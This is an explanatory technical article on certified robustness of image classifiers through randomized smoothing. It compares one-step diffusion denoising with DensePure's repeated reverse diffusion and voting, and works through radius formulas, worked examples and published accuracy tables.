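# The cost of repeated reverse diffusion in certified defences, and what faster sampling does to certified accuracy

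## Certified robustness by adding noise, and diffusion models as denoisers

A certified defence is an image classifier that comes with a proof, for each picture it certifies, that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the label. For large networks, this proof usually comes from randomized smoothing, which adds different random noise to thousands of copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on noisy pictures, so many of the strongest smoothing defences since 2022 first clean each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. A diffusion model normally takes many small steps, each of which requires a full pass through a large network. Running all these steps dozens of times on each copy and taking a majority vote can raise accuracy further, but it also multiplies the computation.

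### Adversarial changes and certificates

These defences address adversarial examples. Given a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change to the pixels that flips the label but that no person would notice. Research on certified defences often measures the size of this change by its Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel from black to white, ten pixels by 80 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) that the accuracy of modern undefended classifiers is often close to zero even at half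 that size.

One response is to build a defence, attack it with the known methods and report how often it survives, but the next attack may be better. Cohen and colleagues point out that such a test can show at most that one specific attack found nothing. *Keep It Real* (2025) likewise concludes from the field's history that defences often overstate their robustness when they have not faced strong, tailored attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Diffusion models used to clean inputs without a proof of robustness have a similar record. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts how later evaluations challenged their original robustness figures as too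 high.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, describe a certificate as a lower bound on accuracy under every change within a given radius, whatever algorithm produced the change. Accuracy against any real attack of that size is therefore at least as high as the certified figure. Certified figures tend to look poor beside empirical ones for this reason, and the two should not appear in the same table column.

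The guarantee covers only changes up to a certain Euclidean size. It doesn't usually cover a rotated photograph, for example, because rotation tends to move the image far outside the radius. The guarantee is also conservative, so when the method can't certify an image, an attack may or may not exist. Other certification methods track the possible values inside the network layer by layer, or search exhaustively for an attack. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found that none of these were workable on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Randomized smoothing was workable there because it treats the network as a black box.

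### Randomized smoothing

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, and let f label the result. The smoothed classifier g gives whichever label f would return most often over all possible draws of the noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Write p_A for the probability of the most frequent class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than the radius

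R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes roughly 1, and 0.977 becomes roughly 2. The value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

The argument is short when there are only two classes. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ. The defender knows only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so the guarantee must hold for every classifier that does this, including the one that gives label A least often on the shifted cloud. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted copies, which stays above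 one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula above with p_B = 1 − p_A. Because f could be that worst-case classifier, the probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or several networks in a row. The proof still holds if f draws fresh random numbers every time it runs, as most diffusion models do.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so certification estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, 100 by default, to guess the most likely class. It then classifies a new, much larger batch of N noisy copies, counts how many receive that class, and converts the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A. This is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound for a proportion, as Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *RRISE*.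 The procedure sets p_B to one minus the bound, the most cautious value, so the radius simplifies to σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. It abstains if the bound is one half or less.

The guarantee is therefore statistical. With the usual failure probability α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of issuing a radius that does not hold. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this α and the same 100 selection copies, with N = 10,000, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

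Suppose that σ = 0.5, N = 10,000, and 9,000 of the noisy copies are classified as "dog". The raw share is 0.90, and its lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.890. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 1.23, which multiplied by σ gives a certified radius of roughly 0.61. Using the raw share would have given 0.64, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly here. If 9,900 copies agree instead, the bound rises to about 0.9865 and the radius to about 1.1, an increase of some 80% for nine more percentage points of agreement. The radius grows fastest near unanimity, which is why a defence can gain so much from making its base classifier slightly more consistent. N also caps the radius, because the bound stays below 1 even when every copy agrees.

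Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Wrong labels, abstentions and radii smaller than ε all count as failures. If the picture in the example does show a dog, it counts towards certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 1.0 when the dog label gets 9,000 votes, and at both radii when it gets 9,900.

A larger σ scales up the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got their best certified accuracy at ε = 0.5, 49%, with σ = 0.25. Their best at ε = 3.0 was 12%, with σ = 1.0. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) call it a fundamental limitation of using one σ for all images that no single value does best at both small and large radii. Researchers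 commonly test σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result for each ε. One row of a results table can therefore describe three different classifiers, and running them all on the same input would not preserve every figure in the row.

Certifying an image takes far more computation than labelling it. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one from 100,000. Neither time includes denoising, because their base classifier had no denoiser.

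### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Everything above depends on a base classifier that labels noisy images consistently, which is difficult for a network trained only on clean photographs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied randomized smoothing to a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and could certify only 4% of ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.5. The 2019 work addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images, but that requires a separate training run for each σ and doesn't help someone who can't retrain the model they want to protect.

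Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and put a second network in front of it, a denoiser D that tries to remove the noise. The new base classifier is the pair:

f(x + δ) = f_clf(D(x + δ))

Because the smoothing theorem accepts any f, it applies to the denoiser and classifier together. Certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 rose from 4% to 33% when the denoiser's training could use the classifier's internals, and to 31% when it could not. A ResNet-50 trained on noise from the start reaches about 50%, but the denoiser method also works on models that users can only query. The same team applied it to the commercial image-recognition services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

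The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows exactly. It doesn't have to find or undo the adversarial change. Better denoising raises p_A, and therefore the certified radius, if it makes the labels more consistent. Having a copy of the denoiser doesn't help an attacker within the certified radius, because the proof doesn't depend on keeping the denoiser secret.

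A denoised image can be close to the original in pixel values and still be misclassified. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the original pixels and others to preserve the label the classifier would give the clean image. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, they certified more images with the label-preserving denoisers.

### Forward and reverse diffusion

Each of these custom denoisers handled a single noise level, whereas a diffusion model learns to denoise at every level, from barely visible noise to pure noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the form of diffusion model that most later defences use in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

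The forward process destroys an image gradually. From a clean image x_0 it takes T small steps, and each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · (fresh noise)

The constants β_t are the noise schedule. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 steps, with β_t rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussians is again Gaussian, there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. With ᾱ_t for the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t,

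x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The number ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0, and it records how much of the image is left.

Training uses this shortcut. Pick a clean image, a random step t and random noise ε, and compute x_t. The network receives x_t and t, and its output is a guess at ε, which training scores by squared error. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture, because the equation rearranges to

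x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

with ε̂ for the network's output and x̂_0 for the clean image that it implies. Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict the clean image directly, and early in their experiments the generated pictures came out worse.

The reverse process removes noise step by step. At step t, the network produces ε̂, which the sampler uses to compute the estimate x̂_0. The sampler then blends x̂_0 with the current noisy image and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, which gives an image with the noise level of step t − 1. It repeats this until the last step, which adds no noise. Each step takes one network evaluation, meaning one forward pass through the diffusion model. Because of the fresh noise, two runs that start from the same noisy image generally produce different clean images.

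To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise at step T and works down to step 0, but it can skip steps. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained models with T = 4,000 and got good pictures from as few as 50 evaluations, after letting the network learn how much fresh noise to add at each step. They also replaced the linear noise schedule with a cosine one, in which ᾱ_t falls more slowly. The same step number can therefore mean quite different amounts of noise in two models.

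### From σ to a starting timestep

A smoothed copy is an image with a known amount of noise on it, so the reverse process can start partway, at the step where the noise level matches. The two kinds of noisy image differ in form, though. Randomized smoothing produces x + δ, the image at full strength plus noise of variance σ². The diffusion model's own x_t contains the image shrunk by √ᾱ_t, plus noise of variance 1 − ᾱ_t. Multiply the smoothed copy by √ᾱ_t and the image parts agree, while the variance of its noise becomes ᾱ_t σ². Setting that equal to 1 − ᾱ_t gives

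σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t, or equivalently ᾱ_t = 1 / (1 + σ²)

The ratio on the right of the first equation increases with t, so the search is simple. Zhang and colleagues count t up from zero until the ratio reaches σ², and *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes the step whose ᾱ_t is nearest to 1/(1 + σ²). All of this happens after the noise is added to the image, so it is part of the base classifier and the certificate still holds.

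The units are easy to get wrong. Diffusion models work with pixel values from −1 to 1, whereas the robustness literature states σ and ε for values from 0 to 1. Stretching the range doubles every distance. Noise of σ = 0.25 in the literature's units is noise of 0.5 to the diffusion model, and the doubled figure is the one that belongs in the equation. In the other direction, a radius that comes out in the model's units has to be halved before anyone compares it with published results, as Carlini and colleagues do. For the three customary noise levels and the straight-line schedule with 1,000 steps, the arithmetic gives:

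| σ, pixels from 0 to 1 | σ, pixels from −1 to 1 | ᾱ_t | Starting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.80 | about 145 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | about 260 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | about 400 |

A complete reverse run on this schedule would thus take between about 145 and 400 network evaluations for one noisy copy of one image.

Heavier noise also increases the effect of the network's errors on the estimated clean image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, substitute the forward equation into the formula for x̂_0 and find that the error in the estimated clean image is √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) times the error in the predicted noise. At the matching timestep that factor equals σ, so the same error in ε̂ produces four times as much error in the image at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25.

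Three numbers determine how much computation a certificate needs when it uses a diffusion model in this way. N is the number of noisy copies that the defence classifies to certify one image. Each run of the reverse process takes b steps, and Xiao and colleagues keep b small by using only an evenly spaced selection of the timesteps. K is the number of separate runs on each noisy copy. Each run produces a label, and a majority vote among the K labels decides how that copy counts.

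## Denoising in one step: the cheapest diffusion defence

A diffusion model uses the least compute here when b and K are both set to 1, so that each noisy copy goes through the network once. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues built a defence this way and called it diffusion denoised smoothing. It combines a published diffusion model with a published image classifier, without further training of either.

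### The procedure

To certify an image x at noise level σ, the defence does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep t whose noise level matches σ, and multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t.
3. Run the diffusion network once on the result to get the predicted noise ε̂, and compute the clean image x̂_0 that it implies.
4. Give x̂_0 to the classifier and record the label.
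5. Repeat with new noise N times, count the labels and convert the count into a radius as in any other smoothing defence.

Step 3 uses the formula for x̂_0 from the reverse process. With the rescaled copy √ᾱ_t(x + δ) in place of x_t, it simplifies to

x̂_0 = (x + δ) − σ · ε̂

where σ is in the diffusion model's units. The network estimates the noise pattern, and the defence scales that pattern to the right strength and subtracts it. An ordinary reverse process would continue from this first estimate, but here it is the final one.

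With one-step denoising, a certificate takes about N network evaluations, a small fraction of what complete reverse runs would need. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that this certificate carries the same guarantee as one from several-step denoising.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the one-step formula is deterministic. The same noisy copy always produces the same clean image, so running the formula again on that copy and taking a vote would change nothing.

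### An average of plausible images

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy copy. The posterior mean is the average of these images, weighted by how plausible each one is. A posterior sample is a single image drawn at random with the same weights. A perfectly trained network would return the posterior mean in one step, while a perfect run of the full random process would return a posterior sample.

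The one-step result follows from training on squared error. *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a short proof. Let m be the posterior mean for the noisy image x_t, and x̂ any estimate computed from x_t. The error splits into two parts:

x_0 − x̂ = (x_0 − m) + (m − x̂)

The first part averages to zero for any given x_t, so the cross term vanishes when both sides are squared and averaged. What remains is

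E‖x_0 − x̂‖² = E‖x_0 − m‖² + E‖m − x̂‖²

No estimate can reduce the first term, because the noisy image doesn't contain the missing information. The second term is zero only when x̂ = m. Any prediction of the noise implies a prediction of the image, so the best noise prediction also gives the posterior mean.

Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives, gives the same average in another form:

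E[x | x + δ] = (x + δ) + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x + δ)

Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images, and the gradient ∇ log p_σ points towards images that are more probable at that noise level. The formula is exact, so one step gives the posterior mean, apart from any error in the network's estimate of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for an imperfect network, the distance between the one-step output and the mean of the ideal reverse process is at most a constant times the network's training loss on the noisy image. The bound is loose under heavy noise because part of that loss comes from uncertainty about the clean image, which even a perfect network cannot remove.

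The posterior mean may not look like any real image, because averaging blurs a photograph. Suppose a noisy pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). The mean is grey (0.5), with a squared error of 0.25 whichever colour was right. A posterior sample is black or white, which looks more natural, but it is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. In general, a posterior sample has, on average, twice the squared error of the posterior mean.

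### The 2022 results

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier that labels 88.6% of clean validation images correctly. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images with N = 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they used a 50-million-parameter diffusion model and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT) that is 97.9% accurate on clean images, and they certified the whole test set with N = 100,000. The table gives their certified accuracy, in per cent, without fine-tuning, next to the earlier results they compared it with.

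| Benchmark | Radius ε | One-step diffusion | Custom denoisers (2020) | Best earlier method of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1 | 33.0 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3 | 14.0 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 38.1 | 6.0 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 29.5 | – | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 13.1 | – | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 76.7 | 56.0 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 41.0 | 63.4 |
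| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 32.1 | 19.0 | 39.8 |

Salman and colleagues had left open how to build a denoiser that would match classifiers trained on noisy images. At small radii, the diffusion model outperformed those classifiers. Carlini and colleagues say their defence beats all earlier ones on ImageNet up to ε = 2, but in their own table it leads clearly only at 0.5 and 1.0, and a 2021 ensemble method by Yang and colleagues is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0.

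Some of that lead comes from the classifier. BEiT was trained on additional images, while none of the earlier ImageNet methods in the comparison used extra data. Carlini and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 by replacing the ViT with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy fell to 70.6% at ε = 0.25 and 55.7% at ε = 0.5. Both figures are almost 15 points above the custom denoisers, but below the 71.0% and 60.4% reached by the best earlier methods without extra data. The diffusion model therefore seems to explain most of the advantage over older denoisers, while the advantage over classifiers trained on noise depended on a stronger classifier.

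Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step defence with the same diffusion models and classifiers on 500 images from each benchmark, and some of their results differ from the original figures by seven to nine points. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 74.0% at ε = 0.5, 47.0% at 1.5 and 19.0% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10 it was 73.8% at 0.25 and 56.2% at 0.5. A different choice of test images would not normally cause differences of seven to nine points. A gain of a few points over the one-step defence is therefore convincing only if the same team ran both methods on the same images.

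The general approach has lasted. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still built their base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser and a classifier.

### Why one step beat the full random process

Carlini and colleagues report that, for certification, standard classifiers recognised images denoised in one step more accurately than images from the full random reverse process. When a diffusion model generates pictures from pure noise, by contrast, many steps give much better results than one.

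They explain this as a loss of information. Before the first step, the network's input contains all the available information about the original picture. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only remove some of that information. The model then fills the gaps with details that look realistic but may not match the original. In effect, the denoiser does part of the classification, because it determines what the blurry object becomes before the image reaches the classifier.

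The paper's evidence for this is mostly example images. Carlini and colleagues added noise with σ = 1.0 to ImageNet photographs, then denoised them both in one step and with the full process. The one-step versions are blurred but mostly faithful. The full process gives sharper pictures, but some show a different object, and BEiT labels them as that object. The appendix adds examples with several random seeds. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the full random process, so we can't tell how often this problem occurs.

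A one-step estimate, like anything else computed from a noisy image, can't contain more information about the original than the noisy image does. Ordinary classifiers do badly on the noisy image even though it has the most information, so accuracy depends on whether the classifier can use the information that remains.

Randomness is a more direct explanation. Suppose that every noisy copy of a dog photograph is 90% likely to show a dog and 10% likely to show a wolf. Even with a perfect reverse process and a perfect classifier, one random run per copy gives "dog" only 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and N = 10,000, as in the earlier example, that certifies a radius of about 0.61. A deterministic method that always chose the likelier animal would give "dog" every time and certify about 1.6, the largest radius possible with those settings. One-step denoising is also deterministic, but it falls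 short of this ideal because the classifier has to recognise a blurred average. It has an advantage over random runs only when the classifier can recognise the animal despite the blur.

Xiao and colleagues measured how extra reverse steps affect certified accuracy, which the example images do not show. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, they compared 2, 5 and 10 steps with a single run per noisy copy. More steps gave lower certified accuracy, and they drew the same conclusion at higher noise levels and on CIFAR-10. They suggest that extra steps improve image quality but also add randomness, which makes a run more likely to end on an image of the wrong class. When they took a majority vote over many runs, more steps raised certified accuracy instead. Voting could not have recovered the label if the extra steps had destroyed the information needed for it.

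Carlini and colleagues also found that a many-step sampler without fresh noise beat one-step denoising, so the number of steps is not in itself the problem. Another possible cause, according to Hedayatnia and colleagues, is that a network's errors build up over a long run. Neither team measured how much of the loss comes from accumulated error and how much from randomness.

### Training on every noise level

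A one-step defence uses the diffusion model at a single noise level. To test whether a denoiser trained only for that level would work better, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They denoised images in one step with each model and measured how often the standard ViT labelled them correctly. The figures below are the percentage of denoised images labelled correctly, not certified accuracy.

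| Noise used in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A model trained at one noise level did very poorly at the others, where accuracy was often close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. More surprisingly, these models also gave lower accuracy than the standard diffusion model at the levels they were trained on, by 6.5 points at σ = 0.25, 12.2 at 0.5 and 9.3 at 1.0.

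At σ = 0.25, most of the gain came from training on lighter noise. Adding all the levels from 0 to 0.25 raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.5%, and adding the rest of the diffusion range raised it by only one more percentage point. At σ = 1.0, training on noise far above the test level reduced accuracy from 46.0% to 44.8%.

A likely reason is that denoising at different levels requires much of the same knowledge about what pictures look like. The network can learn fine detail from lightly noisy images, which still show textures and edges, but has to rely on overall shapes and layout in heavily noisy ones. A network trained on both can combine what it has learned to denoise images at an intermediate level. The experiment shows the benefit but doesn't test this explanation.

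The result helps explain why diffusion models outperformed the custom denoisers of 2020, each of which handled one σ. With a diffusion model, a defender can also choose any σ without training a new one.

### Heavy noise and large radii

One-step denoising works worst at high noise levels. At σ = 1.0, the ImageNet defence labels 60.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.6% for BEiT alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 97.9% to 49.5%. The defence needs this much noise to certify the largest radii, but it then loses much of its accuracy even at radius zero.

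Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model hallucinates features of the wrong class when the input is extremely noisy. Their pictures, however, mostly show this happening in the full reverse process, while one-step images at σ = 1.0 tend to be faithful but blurred. Blur would also cause errors, because the classifier learned from sharp photographs.

Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the mismatch on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. As σ rose, one-step images differed more from the originals in pixel values and on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features. They were still much closer to the originals than the noisy copies. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces the effect of the mismatch on the classifier.

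Large radii also require the noisy copies to agree almost unanimously. Certifying ε = 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires about 98% of them to receive the same label. To certify ε = 3.0 at σ = 1.0 with N = 10,000 and the usual α = 0.001, at most three copies can receive a different label. An image that the defence nearly always recognises can still fail this test. The ensemble method of Yang and colleagues labelled fewer unaltered images correctly than the one-step defence (49.8% against 60.0%) but certified more images at ε = 3.0 (23.4% against 13.1%), evidently because its answers were more consistent under heavy noise.

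The decline is steeper with a weaker classifier. Zhang and colleagues put the one-step denoiser in front of a standard ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy fell from 62.0% at ε = 0.25 to 25.0% at 1.0 and 11.0% at 1.5. At ε = 1.5, a ResNet-110 trained only on noisy images reached 14.0% with no denoiser, and one also trained on adversarial examples reached 28.8%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in audio when they applied one-step denoising to recordings of spoken digits in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. At σ = 0.5, with no attack to certify against, it was less accurate than a classifier trained on noisy recordings (45% against 49%). Its certified accuracy was higher at radius 1.0 (21% against 14%) and at radius 1.5 (13% against 3%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the other classifier may not have trained successfully on such heavy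 noise, in which case the denoiser's lead is due as much to that classifier's poor training as to the denoising itself.

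## Repeating the reverse process and taking a vote

In the dog-and-wolf example, a method that always chose the likelier animal could certify a much larger radius than one that relied on a single random run per noisy copy. DensePure, a defence Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2022, approximates such a method by running the random reverse process many times on the same noisy copy and keeping the most common label.

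### The algorithm

To certify an image x at noise level σ, DensePure does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, then find the matching timestep and rescale the noisy copy, as in one-step denoising.
2. Run the reverse process from there in b steps. Do this K times from the same starting point, with a new random seed each time, to get K clean images.
3. Classify all K images and give the noisy copy the most frequent label.
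4. Repeat with new noise until N copies have labels, then count the labels and convert the count into a radius.

The vote in step 3 averages out the randomness of the diffusion model. Step 4 counts labels as in ordinary randomized smoothing, and each noisy copy adds one label to the count, however many runs produced it.

On the linear schedule at σ = 0.25, a run starts at about step 145, so with b = 10 each evenly spaced step covers 14 or 15 of the original timesteps. The sampler recalculates how much fresh noise to add after each of these longer steps. The main experiments used b = 10 and K = 40, so each noisy copy needed 400 network evaluations instead of one.

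### What a single run draws

Suppose that the reverse process is exact, and write x_a for the noisy image before rescaling. Xiao and colleagues prove that a run then returns the clean image x with a density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / 2σ²)

where p is the density of clean images and σ is in the diffusion model's units. This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is how common x is, and the second is how easily Gaussian noise could have turned x into x_a. A run is therefore likely to end on an image that is both common and close to the noisy one. In the terms used earlier, it returns a posterior sample. The density is zero wherever p is zero, so an exact run always ends on a realistic image, of the kind that the classifier learned from.

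A one-dimensional example in *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how voting over repeated runs differs from one-step denoising. The only clean "images" are the numbers +1 and −1, which are equally common. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the noisy value is 0.2, the posterior mean is also about 0.2, which resembles neither clean image. A single random run of the reverse process returns +1 about 60% of the time and −1 otherwise. A majority vote over forty runs returns +1 about 90% of the time.

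A classifier that only checked whether its input was above zero would also return +1 for the posterior mean, without a vote. Voting over samples helps only if the classifier has trouble with in-between images.

A trained network only approximates the exact reverse process. Xiao and colleagues relate the gap between the two resulting distributions to the network's error in estimating ∇ log p at each noise level, and the gap disappears if that error is zero. They treat time as continuous, so their result leaves out the extra error from covering some 145 timesteps in ten jumps.

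### The densest image and the majority label

To simplify the rest of the analysis, Xiao and colleagues replace the random draw with the densest point, the clean image that maximises the formula above. They then work out which noisy images lead to a densest point with the right label.

Let x_0 be a clean image with the right label and x_0′ one with a different label. Comparing the logarithms of their densities shows that x_0 wins when

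(x_a − x_0) · (x_0′ − x_0) < σ² log(p(x_0) / p(x_0′)) + ½‖x_0′ − x_0‖²

For any given pair, this condition describes a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is halfway between the two images if they are equally common, and it shifts towards x_0′ if x_0 is more common. The condition must hold for every x_0′ with a wrong label, so the region for x_0 is the overlap of many half-spaces. This overlap is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The densest point can be a different image from x_0 as long as its label is right, so the full region is the union of the convex sets around all the images with the right label.

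Suppose that images are points on a line, with a dog at 0, a wolf at 4 and σ = 1, and that the dog is five times as common as the wolf. The dog is the more likely original for every noisy value below about 2.4. If we add a second dog at 1, as common as the first, it is more likely than the wolf up to about 3.0. A noisy value of 2.8 then leads to the second dog, which has the right label. Adding the second dog has therefore enlarged the region around the first dog where the label is right.

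DensePure's certificates come from randomized smoothing, not from this region. Finding the largest ball inside the union is typically NP-hard, according to Xiao and colleagues, and would also require knowing p, which nobody can write down for photographs.

The analysis also doesn't match the experiments, because it concerns the densest point and they use a vote. The paper gives pseudocode for both versions, which can disagree. Suppose that one wolf image has a 20% chance of being the clean image and ten slightly different dog images have 8% each. The densest point is the wolf, but 80% of runs end on a dog, so the vote will almost certainly be "dog". Voting adds up the probabilities of all the images with the same label. With exact runs, a perfect classifier and enough votes, it finds the most probable label for that noisy copy, and no other rule can be right more often. This is a better argument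 for voting than the theorem about the densest point, and it requires only the formula for a single run.

In practice the densest point also looks different from a sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) took noisy CIFAR-10 images and searched for a clean image of very high density given each one. None of 512 ordinary samples from the same starting point reached that image's density at any noise level they tried. The high-density images were blurry, and in higher-resolution models some looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none. The search is exact only for Gaussian data, so the true densest point could be denser still. Xiao and colleagues' theorem therefore describes an image that DensePure's runs would almost never produce.

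The theory also assumes that the input is close to the original image, because attacks are small. DensePure's diffusion model never receives such an input, because DensePure adds noise to the image first. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 moves an image a distance of about 14, while the certified radii at that noise level are all below 1.

### How voting changes the radius

Zhang and colleagues say that voting improves consistency, which raises p_A. How much it rises depends on how the errors are spread over the noisy copies. Let q be the share of runs on a given noisy copy that give the right label. With one run per copy, p_A is the average of q over all copies. With two classes and very many votes per copy, p_A becomes the share of copies for which q is above one half.

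Suppose σ = 0.25, and half the noisy copies have q = 0.9 while the other half have q = 0.6. One run per copy gives p_A = 0.75 and a radius of about 0.17. With forty votes per copy, and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority is right almost every time for the first half and about 90% of the time for the second. This raises p_A to about 0.95 and the radius to about 0.41.

Voting lowers accuracy on noisy copies that are classified correctly less than half the time. At q = 0.4, forty votes give the right label only about 10% of the time. The table shows the result for several mixtures of noisy copies.

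| Noisy copies | p_A, one run | Radius, one run | p_A, forty votes | Radius, forty votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with q = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 | above 0.999 | 0.84 |
| Half with q = 0.9, half with q = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Three quarters with q = 1, one quarter with q = 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Half with q = 0.9, half with q = 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The first three rows have the same p_A with one run, but voting raises the radius fivefold in the first row and not at all in the third. In the third row, all the errors come from the smoothing noise, which has made a quarter of the copies look like the wrong class. Running the diffusion model again on those copies can't change that.

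These radii are calculated as if p_A were known exactly. With N = 10,000 and the usual α = 0.001, allowing for sampling error would reduce the radius of 0.17 to about 0.16 and the radius of 0.41 to about 0.39.

With more than two classes, the right label only has to be the most frequent. Voting can therefore help a copy with q = 0.4 if the wrong answers are scattered over many classes, but it will hurt if most of them go to a single similar-looking class.

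### Why the certificate is still valid

With DensePure, the base classifier can label the same noisy copy differently on two occasions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies, because they state it for "any deterministic or random function". To see why, let h(z) be the probability, over all possible seeds, that the K-run vote on a noisy image z gives label A. The votes are random, but h is an ordinary fixed function with values between 0 and 1, and p_A is its average over the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that moving the original image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of such an average by at most d/σ. Here Φ⁻¹ of the average starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), and label A keeps its majority while this value stays above zero, so an attacker has to move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the usual radius.

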